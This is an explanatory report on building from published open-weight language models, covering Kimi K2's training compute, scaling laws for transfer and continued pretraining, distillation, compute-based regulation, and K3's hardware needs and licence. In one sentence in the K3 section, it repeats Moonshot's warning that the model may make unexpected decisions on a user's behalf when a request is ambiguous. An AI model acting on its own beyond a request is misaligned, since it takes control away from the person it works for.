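# Building on published pretrained models: what it saves and what it means for controlling compute

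## What is reused when training starts from published weights

Some developers of large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, train from scratch. They start with a network whose internal numbers are random and pay for all the computation that makes those numbers useful. Others download numbers that another developer has already trained and published, and train those further. This second practice is now routine. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen model family in a 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, though some of these are compressed copies rather than retrained models.

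Starting from published weights spares a developer much of the cost of a new model. This could help small companies catch up with the leaders, or it could help the leaders most, since they have the computing power to add the most further training. Which of these happens also matters for policy, because the United States and the European Union have both tried to oversee advanced AI by monitoring who trains models with very large amounts of computing power.

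### Weights, tokens and stages of training

A model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine which token it predicts next. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, likens them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm turns during training until the predictions are good. After training, the weights are fixed and the model is in effect a very large file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put that file online.

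Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model predicts the next token of some text, the algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, is a useful example because Moonshot described in detail how it was made. Its pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and factual material, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025).

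Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has had little practice at carrying out requests. Post-training supplies that practice. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks itself and receives rewards, often from an automatic check. For K2, Moonshot gathered more than 3,000 real software tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, ran simulated users and tasks against them, and kept only the attempts that a judging model passed. It then applied RL to tasks including mathematics, logic puzzles and programming problems. Moonshot published the weights from both before and after post-training, so a later developer can start from either.

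K2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, as most of the largest open-weight models now are. It has 1.04 trillion weights, many of them in separate blocks called experts. Each token passes through only 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, plus one that all tokens share. The model therefore uses about 32 billion weights per token, called its active parameters. Moonshot chose this design after small-scale experiments in which adding experts, with the number of active experts held fixed, kept improving predictions. A model with 48 times as many experts as active ones needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given accuracy than a model with 8 times as many.

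### The bill for pretraining

The unit of computing effort is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a research organisation's database of AI models, contains the standard way to estimate how many of them a training run took. To process a token, the model multiplies by each active weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per weight. Training then needs a backward pass, the calculation of how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much again. So each active weight costs about 6 FLOP for every token:

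training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For K2 the sum is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. (Someone who put in all 1.04 trillion weights by mistake would get a figure more than 30 times too high, since idle experts do no arithmetic.)

A single Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, would need about 300 years at peak speed to complete K2's pretraining. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an A100 running at that speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Moonshot used a cluster of Nvidia H800s. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that such chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent and reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining. On those assumptions, K2's run would have cost between $4 million and $17 million. This is a rough conversion,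 not Moonshot's own accounting.

A developer who downloads K2 does not have to repeat that training. By the same rule, training the weights on 10 billion more tokens from the developer's own field would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one part in 1,500 of what Moonshot used.

The rule is approximate. It ignores computation that grows with the length of text a model reads at once, though this probably matters little here because most of K2's pretraining used sequences of 4,096 tokens. Epoch AI considers estimates accurate to within a factor of three when the inputs don't have to be guessed. The K2 figure also covers only pretraining. Leaving out fine-tuning made little difference in 2024, when Heim and Koessler put its compute at usually around 1% of pretraining, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Developers, including Moonshot, have since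 put more compute into RL, so those percentages are probably out of date.

The FLOP count leaves out the training efficiency that anyone who downloads K2 also gets. DeepSeek V3, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than K2. Yet in Moonshot's own tests, K2 scored 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems to fix, against 38.8 for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* attributes this kind of progress to more efficient training rather than to substantially more compute.

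### What else comes with the file

Much of the efficiency comes from work on data. Good text is scarce, and a model trained too often on the same passage starts to memorise it, so Moonshot used a language model to reword reliable texts in several styles and checked the rewordings against the originals. An early version of K2 scored 28.94% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after training once on each of ten rewordings, compared with 23.76% after training ten times on the original text. Everyone who starts from K2's weights benefits from this work without needing to have the text.

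Starting from published weights also reuses what the developer learned from failed and exploratory runs. Before training K2, Moonshot trained a smaller model with 9 billion active parameters, and some of its internal values climbed past 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. The engineers developed a correction that caps those values and tested that it did no harm. K2 then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its error. The engineers also had to spread the model over groups of 256 chips and keep those chips busy while data moved between them.

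Denain and Wu's estimates indicate how large this hidden part can be. They estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Taken at face value, these figures mean the companies spent three to nine dollars on other computing for every dollar spent on final runs, though I would not multiply K2's bill by that ratio.

 

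The estimates have wide error bars and measure money rather than FLOP. Some of the exploration will also have contributed to later models. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the results of the exploration that are built into them, with no record of what failed.

### What stays behind

Published weights do not come with their training data. *Born To Be Agentic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists K2's training datasets and specific training methods as undisclosed, even though Moonshot's report is detailed. For this reason, the computer scientist James Landay, whom Krywko interviewed, insists that "open weight" does not mean "open source". An open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how it was made, although researchers still argue over how much that requires. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional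 commission, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish source code along with the weights, but this may be only the code that runs the model, not the code that trained it.

Developers who have the weights but not the training data cannot check whether the data included test questions, or remove a doubtful source and retrain. Developers also don't learn from the weights how to run a cluster for weeks or recognise a training run that is going wrong. A company that has only adapted other people's models may be unable to make a replacement if new releases stop.

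### From ImageNet to Qwen

Reusing trained weights is an older practice than chatbots. In the early 2010s, ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, became the main training dataset for image recognition. Researchers noticed that a network trained to sort those photographs into a thousand categories had learned to detect edges, textures and shapes in ways that were useful for other pictures. A hospital group with a few thousand scans, too few to train a network from scratch, could instead retrain an ImageNet network on them.

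Text followed in 2018 with BERT, which Google pretrained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. Google published the weights, and others adapted them to tasks such as sorting reviews or finding the answer to a question in a passage, often within hours on a single chip. But when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it did not publish the weights, and most leading American developers have since done the same with their best models.

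Meta's Llama, first released in 2023, did much to popularize open-weight chat models. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, Llama's use as a starting point for other models peaked in the second half of 2024, after the release of Llama 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen succeeded it in that role. Alibaba published Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and a year later Qwen passed Llama in total downloads, reaching 942 million by March 2026.

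After DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in early 2025, the Chinese companies Baidu and Moonshot, which had mostly kept their models closed, began releasing them openly within months, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. Download counts are a crude measure of reuse because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Fine-tuned models are better evidence, and they also show a shift toward Chinese models. The Decoder, reporting a Stanford analysis, says 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base. Among scientific papers that used a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

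Giving away an expensive model can make commercial sense. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that Chinese laboratories are short of chips because of US export controls, and that publishing the weights lets other companies' data centres serve the model. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, K2's much larger successor, in July 2026, and within three days had more customers than it could handle.

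### Imitation through a paid interface

A company can also use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's outputs, without ever seeing that model's weights. It pays for access like any other customer, sends many questions, and trains on the answers. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude this way, though this is Anthropic's account of a competitor. The evidence is even weaker for Z.ai. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned to do so from AI-generated text on the web.

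People often confuse imitating a model by training on its answers with starting from published weights. Imitation yields only text, so the imitator still needs a model to train on it, either its own or a published one. The text also covers only the behaviour the imitator thought to ask about. A provider can watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but a developer that has published its weights can't cut off users this way. A company can also combine the two practices, for example by starting from Qwen's weights and training on Claude's answers.

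### Why governments took an interest in compute

Data, algorithms and trained models are all easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for regulating AI through hardware on this fact in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Taking down a paper that has been posted online does not remove the copies. Chips, by contrast, can each be used by only one user at a time, and their owners can exclude others. They are also easy to count, and large numbers of them are difficult to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Operators could still disguise a data centre or build it underground, and finding one does not reveal what runs inside it.

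One manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator therefore has few companies to ask about the largest training runs.

Cost is another reason to regulate by training compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. A rule that applies only above a high amount of compute therefore spares small developers and falls on those who can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, long before anyone could test the finished model, and that a cloud provider can verify it without learning trade secrets. They grant that compute is an imperfect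 proxy for risk and want it used only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. American and European rules of 2023 and 2024 used it in much that way.

Moonshot's H800s stayed in a data centre, where someone could count them or cut their power, but the weights trained on them are now on the computer of anyone who chose to download them.

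## Estimating how much data and compute the reuse saves

A developer who downloads K2's weights saves the training they would otherwise have needed to get an equally good model for their own purpose. This is less than the about 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Moonshot used to pretrain K2, and can be far less, because someone who wants a model for writing Python, or for Hindi, would never have repeated all of that training. A developer with enough data of their own can save nothing.

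### Comparing two runs at the same loss

To measure the saving, researchers train the same network twice on the same new data, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones. The second run is continued pretraining, although most of the studies below call it fine-tuning. The researchers then compare the two networks by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and these losses are averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better, but it never reaches zero because language can't be predicted perfectly.

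With the same amount of new data, a pretrained network usually reaches a lower loss than one trained from scratch. The practical value of a 0.2 difference in loss is hard to judge, so researchers estimate how much more data the network trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained network's loss. A developer can price that extra data, measured in characters or tokens, and convert it to compute using the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

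Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) to measure how much a model learns about Python from pretraining on English text.

### From English text to Python code

They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, in three ways. Some models started from random weights and trained only on Python. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of text from the web, Wikipedia and books, and then on Python. A third group trained first on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then on Python. The Python dataset contained about 22 billion characters from public GitHub repositories, and the team kept 3% of it for testing. They varied model size and the amount of Python each over four orders of magnitude, and trained every model until its loss stopped improving.

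The team defined "effective data transferred" as the extra Python that a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match the pretrained one. For models pretrained on text, a simple power law fitted the results:

T = 19,000 × F^0.18 × N^0.38

T is the effective data transferred and F is the Python available for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and word position. For a model with 40 million parameters, the formula gives these values:

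| Python the developer has (characters) | Effective data transferred (characters) | Transferred per character owned |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |
| 300 million | 494 million | 1.6 |

With 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, pretraining on English was worth 475 times as much Python as the developer had. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 directly off their measured curves for the same case, so the formula is off by about a factor of two even in their own example. It is accurate enough to estimate orders of magnitude, but not to set budgets. The bottom row is the least certain because the formula only fits when data is scarce, which the team defined as at most a tenth of the data needed to bring a model of that size within 1% of its best possible loss.

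With these exponents, doubling the Python data raises the transferred amount by only 13%. Using a starting model with ten times as many parameters raises it 2.4-fold, about as much as a hundredfold increase in Python would. When the team held the Python data fixed and made the models larger, the models trained from scratch soon stopped improving because they had run out of data, while the pretrained ones kept improving. A developer with little data therefore gains most from reuse, and gains more if they can run a large starting model.

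Pretraining on material closer to the target also helped. For models whose pretraining included other programming languages, the fitted constant was 210,000 instead of 19,000, and the exponent on Python fell to 0.096. With 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining gave these models the equivalent of 550 million characters, nearly four times as much as pretraining on text alone. With 300 million characters, the ratio fell to about two.

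The team concluded that most of the benefit came from the text itself, not from the Python that web text contains. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-only models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If Python already in the text explained this, adding that much more to the pretraining data should have doubled the effective data. When the team added it, the effective data rose 4.5-fold.

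### When pretraining stops helping

The saving shrinks as the developer's own dataset grows, because the model can eventually learn the same things from that data. A model pretrained on English has already learned what the words in comments and function names mean. A model trained from scratch doesn't learn this from very little Python, but it does from hundreds of millions of characters, along with Python's grammar. Hernandez and colleagues speculate that pretraining covers part of what the model needs for the new task, but more thinly than the task's own data would.

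The compute saving also disappears as the amount of Python data grows. With 300 million characters of Python, fine-tuning reached a given loss with less compute than training from scratch, especially for the larger models. With about 30 times as much Python, the best results for a given amount of compute were about the same either way. Both comparisons leave out the compute used for pretraining, which is fair for someone who downloads the weights. The data and compute savings can differ because repeated passes over the same text use more compute but no additional data. On the smallest dataset, the pretrained models also needed two to five times fewer passes.

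With still more data, pretraining hurt performance. Given more than 100 million characters of Python, models with only a million parameters did better when trained from scratch. The pretrained models could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. The team called this ossification, as if pretraining had fixed the weights in a state that suited English and kept them from adapting to Python. However, they had chosen their training settings for models trained from scratch on text, and thought better settings might fix the problem. They also warned that large models might not behave this way.

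Researchers in computer vision had already seen a milder version of this. Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár reported in 2018 that networks trained from scratch to find objects in photographs performed as well as networks pretrained on ImageNet, provided they trained for longer.

### More data or more pretraining

Hernandez and colleagues did not study what happens when the starting model has trained for longer. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did, using a model from the Pythia suite, whose developers published copies of the weights saved at many points during training. Barnett took 15 such copies of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the earliest after about 0.5 billion tokens and the last after 300 billion. He fine-tuned each on ten sizes of five datasets, 750 runs in all, and fitted this formula:

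loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, each of about 2.1 million tokens, and f is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. The term A × p^−α shrinks as pretraining goes on, but G does not. Barnett calls G the transfer gap because it represents the part of the problem that only data from the task itself can reduce.

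The five datasets were meant to differ from ordinary web text to varying degrees. GPT-3.5 wrote one of them, a set of biographies of people in an invented world, so those facts could not have been in Pythia's training data. The mathematics papers and the statistics textbook came out after that data was assembled. The emails, from the energy company Enron, were part of it. The last dataset was the genome of a house cat.

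The table gives the gap for each. Its last two columns show how much of the excess loss (the loss above E) a developer would remove by doubling one input, calculated from the formula at the final checkpoint using Barnett's fitted values.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Removed by doubling pretraining | Removed by doubling fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 2.57 | 0.7% | 8% |
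| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 2.6% | 8% |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 6% | 10% |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.6% | 15% |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 8% | 4% |

Doubling the pretraining is the better choice only for the mathematics papers. For the biographies, even unlimited further pretraining would remove less than 2% of the excess loss, which makes sense because GPT-3.5 invented the world they describe, so no web page covers it.

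The formula also shows how to divide a budget between pretraining and data. At the best split, spending on pretraining divided by spending on data equals α/β times the share of the bracket that more pretraining could still remove. If Pythia's 300 billion tokens were the right amount to buy, a developer working on the biographies should have spent about nine dollars on data for every dollar of pretraining. For the mathematics papers, it would be about 40 cents. Someone who downloads weights gets the pretraining free and can spend the whole budget on data. Where the gap is large, this favours whoever owns the data, which may well be a hospital or a law firm rather than a leading AI company.

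The percentages are not very reliable. Barnett's largest fine-tuning set had 1,100 tokens, about two pages of text, which is easy to double. We can infer little from results at that size about a company choosing between one million pages and two. The gap is also an imperfect measure of how different two kinds of data are. The cat genome is the least like English of the five datasets, yet its gap is small. Barnett attributes this to DNA being so hard to predict that there is little for any model to learn. The emails have a larger gap than the mathematics papers, even though Pythia's training data included the emails. The 95% interval for the mathematics papers runs from 0.00 to 0.17, so they may have no gap.

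### Starting models that have trained for too long

Barnett's formula leaves no room for ossification. In it, a better-pretrained model always ends with a lower loss, and by the same proportion of the excess however much new data the developer adds. Later experiments with far more data fit a different pattern. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 trainings on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. The models trained first on web text and then mainly on code or mathematics, although some runs enlarged the model between the two stages. This formula fitted best:

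loss = A × P^−a × S^(−b + c × log P) + E

P is the number of tokens in the first stage and S is the number in the second. A longer first stage lowers the loss at which the second stage begins, but it also weakens the exponent on S, so each additional second-stage token reduces the loss by less. Liew and Kato also fitted a formula of the same form as Barnett's to their runs on a 100-million-parameter model. Its typical error was 43% larger than that of their own formula on code and 92% larger on mathematics.

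If their formula held indefinitely, a model with less pretraining would eventually overtake one with more. They looked for this by training small models on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs was too large to tell whether it happened. There is good evidence that long pretraining slows later learning, at least in models of up to a billion parameters, but they could not show that it ends in a worse model.

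*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) makes the stronger claim that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, and reports this for several models of different sizes. Its theoretical analysis suggests that the damage is worst when the new task is unlike the pretraining data. Liew and Kato point out that developers now train even quite small models on trillions of tokens. A published model may therefore be an excellent starting point for training on a modest amount of new data but a disappointing one for training on a very large amount.

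### How much data it takes for scratch training to win

In *ATLAS*, a large study of multilingual training, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured when training from scratch overtakes starting from pretrained weights. They trained models on 420 languages for a trillion tokens, then continued training on one language at a time, and compared these with models of the same size trained from scratch on each language alone. At 2 billion parameters, the models that started from multilingual weights were ahead at first in all eight languages they plotted. Training from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Training a model of this size on that many tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^21 to 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

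Larger models reach the crossover later. The compute needed to reach it grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.65, so doubling the model's size raises the number of tokens needed by about 57%. The paper gives two different constants for this law, but only the smaller, about 1.1 million, agrees with the measured crossovers. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the smaller constant gives 206 billion tokens, while the larger gives nearly 2 trillion.

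Few developers have 144 billion tokens of data. These results favour starting from published weights by a wide margin for most of the world's languages and for most companies' private documents. Training from scratch is a real alternative only for developers with enormous datasets and the compute to use them.

These estimates leave out the compute used to train the starting model. By the usual rule, the trillion-token multilingual run took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, between three and seven times as much as the from-scratch runs had used when they caught up. A developer who had to train that model first, just to serve one language, would have done better to train from scratch if they had enough text in that language. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), which also studies language adaptation, adds the base model's pretraining compute to the total for every later checkpoint. That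 total measures all the compute that went into a model, but it overstates how much a developer who downloaded the weights had to use.

Pretraining can also change what a developer should buy, as a study from particle physics shows. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. They compared training from scratch with four kinds of pretraining at 12 model sizes, from about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters, and repeated each setup five times, for a total of 300 runs. The pretrained networks first trained on about 25.6 million simulated jets, and every network then trained on about 77 million more.

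The team then worked out how best to divide a growing compute budget between a larger network and more data. For networks trained from scratch, the best use of ten times the compute was a network about 3.3 times as large and three times as much data. For networks pretrained on the most varied set of jets, it was a network only 1.7 times as large and six times as much data. The corresponding exponents for model size were 0.517 and 0.224. The researchers think that what a network learns in pretraining partly substitutes for extra parameters.

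The results depended heavily on the pretraining data. Pretraining only on jets from ordinary quarks and gluons lowered the loss but barely changed the best split. The more varied sets also resembled the final task more closely, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of variety and similarity. With those sets, the loss fell at all 12 network sizes, and most for the larger networks, even though each network trained on three times as many new jets as it had seen in pretraining. Small networks evidently do not always ossify. The team did not calculate how much data this saved, and networks this small, sorting particles into ten classes, are only a loose guide to language models.

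### Making an estimate

A developer with a dataset and a published model in mind can run the same comparison on a small scale. Barnett's 750 runs took about 5 × 10^16 FLOP in total, less than a millionth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 70B.

1. Choose a family of published models that includes some small ones, and keep back a random sample of the new data for testing.
2. Fine-tune a small model on 1%, 10% and all of the remaining data. Train the same architecture from random weights on the same three portions. Repeat this with at least one other model size.
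3. Plot the from-scratch losses against the amount of data. For each fine-tuned model, find the amount at which the from-scratch curve reaches the same loss, and subtract the data actually used. If the curve never gets that low, the result is only a minimum.
4. Fit a power law to these savings and extend it, cautiously, to the intended model and dataset.
5. Convert both runs to compute by the usual rule, counting every pass over the data, and take the difference.

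Suppose a pretrained model with a billion weights reaches the same loss after one pass over 2 billion new tokens as a from-scratch model would after one pass over 20 billion. Reuse then saves 18 billion tokens and about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, or four days on a single A100 at peak speed, so in this case the data is worth far more than the compute. A developer with hundreds of billions of tokens should extend the small from-scratch runs until their loss curve meets the pretrained model's, since the saving at full scale could be negative.

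One shortcut requires testing the large model only once. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) train small models from scratch on the new data and fit a curve of loss against compute. They then measure the published model's loss on that data and find the compute at which the curve reaches the same loss, which they call the model's equivalent pretraining compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, they got 7.0 × 10^20 FLOP, measured on a mix of general text, mathematics and code. By the usual rule, its actual pretraining took 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 400 times as much.

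Some of that difference may be real, because not everything the model learned helps with the new data. But the curve was fitted to models with only 100 million and 500 million parameters, and near the bottom of the curve, a small error in the loss produces a very large error in the compute. Zhou and colleagues use the figure to choose a learning rate and a batch size. A rough value is enough for that, but as an estimate of the saving, the figure could be wrong by a large factor.

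Any estimate of this kind is based on loss, which doesn't measure capability directly. Loss averages over every token, including the many easy ones, so it can fall steadily while a model still fails at tasks that require a long series of correct steps. Hernandez and colleagues preferred loss partly because it follows simpler equations than test scores do. They also said it was unclear how far their findings would apply to supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The method therefore can't measure the value of K2's post-training, and a developer who wants a model that uses software tools may care more about that training than about any improvement in loss on plain text.

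The other difficulty is that these studies used much smaller models than K2. The largest had 8 billion parameters, a quarter of the number K2 uses for each token, and most had far fewer. Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained on far less text than Moonshot did. They found that larger models transfer more of what they have learned, which suggests that reusing K2 should save more than the formulas predict. Liew and Kato found that longer pretraining makes later training less effective, which suggests that reuse should save less than predicted for anyone with a great deal of new data. None of these experiments came close to the scale needed to show which effect is stronger.

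## Choosing a published model and continuing its training

A developer who starts from published weights has to accept the publisher's decisions about size, format and licence. For example, Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released on 27 July 2026, is one of the strongest open-weight models, but few organisations have hardware that can hold it.

### Picking the starting model

Overall rankings are weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular job. Suppose a law firm is choosing between K3 and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, reports outside evaluators' scores on two legal tests. K3 leads by 94.6 to 91.0 on Harvey Lab-AA and by 44.2 to 31.3 on Legal Research Bench. If the firm's work resembles the first test, a smaller model may serve nearly as well. A sample of the firm's own work would be a better guide than either score, and some users have no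 other guide. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical language models, looked for German test questions in HealthBench, a benchmark of about 5,000 medical conversations. Only 29 were originally in German, too few for a stable comparison.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Training it on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a little over three times what K2 needs. The memory needed depends instead on the total number of weights, because the next token may go to any of K3's 896 experts, so all of them have to stay loaded.

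Moonshot stores the weights in a 4-bit format to keep the download small, but it is still 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could just hold the file, with almost no room for the text the model is processing. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips or eight AMD MI355Xs. Users of the Nvidia B200 need at least 16. vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3* (2026), also lists a configuration with two servers of older H200s.

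Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips for efficiency, because the model costs less per user to run when many chips share fast connections. The model can be loaded on fewer chips.

Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out chips, got K3 running on 32 H100s at $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month. Its test doesn't show how many people could use the model at once. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, $64 buys about 4.3 million tokens. Leaving aside input tokens, which are cheaper, an organisation that generates fewer than that each hour would save nothing by renting the chips. It might still rent them to keep its documents private or to change the weights.

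Training all of a model's weights takes much more memory than running the model. With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, and a common mix of number formats, each weight needs about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its latest correction, four for a more precise copy and eight for two running averages. K3 therefore needs 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 H100s, plus the memory needed to process the training text. A model with 8 billion weights needs 128 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. Small developers can download K3, but only organisations with large clusters can retrain all of it.

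Software can also be an obstacle, because programs for serving and training models often assume a standard architecture, and K3's is unusual. Moonshot avoided a delay by working with outside programmers before the release. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced tools for running the model and for reinforcement learning on the day the weights came out.

Developers planning continued pretraining should also check whether there is a base model, because training on plain text tends to weaken what post-training added. K2 has a base model, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* recommends it to builders who want full control over fine-tuning. The K3 card describes only a post-trained model that always reasons before it answers. Anyone who adapts that model also inherits its behavior. Moonshot AI warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request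 is ambiguous, and that its output may become unstable if a program fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it.

The 4-bit format also makes continued training harder, because most training updates are smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values. A developer normally has to convert the weights to a finer format first.

### What Kimi K3's licence allows

Moonshot AI lets anyone use, modify and sell K3 without paying a fee, but two of its conditions affect larger businesses. Both also apply to models derived from K3.

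The first concerns what the licence calls "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders use or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The limit applies to all their revenue, not just what they earned from K3.

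The second, a branding rule, requires commercial products that use K3 to display the model's name prominently if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Neither condition covers internal use, but use is no longer internal once the model's outputs reach third parties. If an insurer fine-tunes K3 only to help its staff search old claims, neither condition applies. If K3 also writes to customers, the exemption no longer covers the insurer. It still needs no agreement with Moonshot, because it isn't selling access to a model, but a large enough service would have to carry the name "Kimi K3". The same is true of a software company that builds K3 into a specific feature of its product.

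Willison points out that K2's licence had only the branding rule. The new condition targets cloud companies that would otherwise compete with Moonshot to sell access to Moonshot's own model. The blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Small developers keep nearly all the freedom they had with K2, although those in the United States must also consider possible government restrictions on the model.

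### Continued pretraining, step by step

Continued pretraining needs only text, not example questions or answers. The difficult part is choosing the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in response to each error. Developers usually raise it over the first steps of pretraining and then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak or less. Published weights generally come from the end of that schedule. If training continues at the final rate, the model learns new material slowly, but raising the rate to speed this up also overwrites what the model learned earlier.

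The standard procedure tries to get the fast learning without the damage:

1. Raise the learning rate again over the first steps. This also gives the training algorithm time to rebuild its running averages, which publishers rarely release.
2. Mix some of the old data in with the new, a practice called replay. New text alone gives the model no reason to keep an ability that the text never exercises.
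3. Lower the learning rate over the rest of the run, so that the weights settle.
4. Test the model on the new material and on its old abilities. If it has forgotten too much, add more old data or use a lower peak rate.

Much of this recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), in which Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a developer with a new dataset could update an existing model instead of training a new one on the old and new data together. In their main test, they trained a model with 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then on another 300 billion from a different English collection, with 5% replay. It matched a model trained from scratch on both collections in final loss and average benchmark score. Training from scratch took 600 billion tokens, so updating the existing model took half as much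 compute.

They also switched a model with 405 million weights from English to German training data, using 25% replay, and again roughly matched full retraining. Varying the length of the renewed warm-up from zero to 2% of the run made no noticeable difference.

Raising and then lowering the learning rate improved learning but increased forgetting, which is why replay mattered. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that raising the rate could cause more forgetting than was necessary to learn the new data. They proposed schedules that hold the rate steady for most of the run to reduce the need to raise it later.

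The result helps developers who have the original training data, as Ibrahim and colleagues effectively did. Someone who starts from K2 must instead replay public text that may resemble Moonshot's data, and may not notice the loss of an ability they didn't think to test. Another remedy, blending the adapted model's weights with those of its source, needs no old data. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* did this for each adapted model and measured accuracy on medical questions before and after blending.

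### Adapting a model to a new language

One team built Portuguese models both from scratch and from published models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a model with about 0.6 billion weights that the team trained from scratch. It did well on the easier half of their Portuguese tests, but doing well on the harder half required far more data than they could train on. They then took base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and continued training them on 50 to 100 billion tokens of Portuguese.

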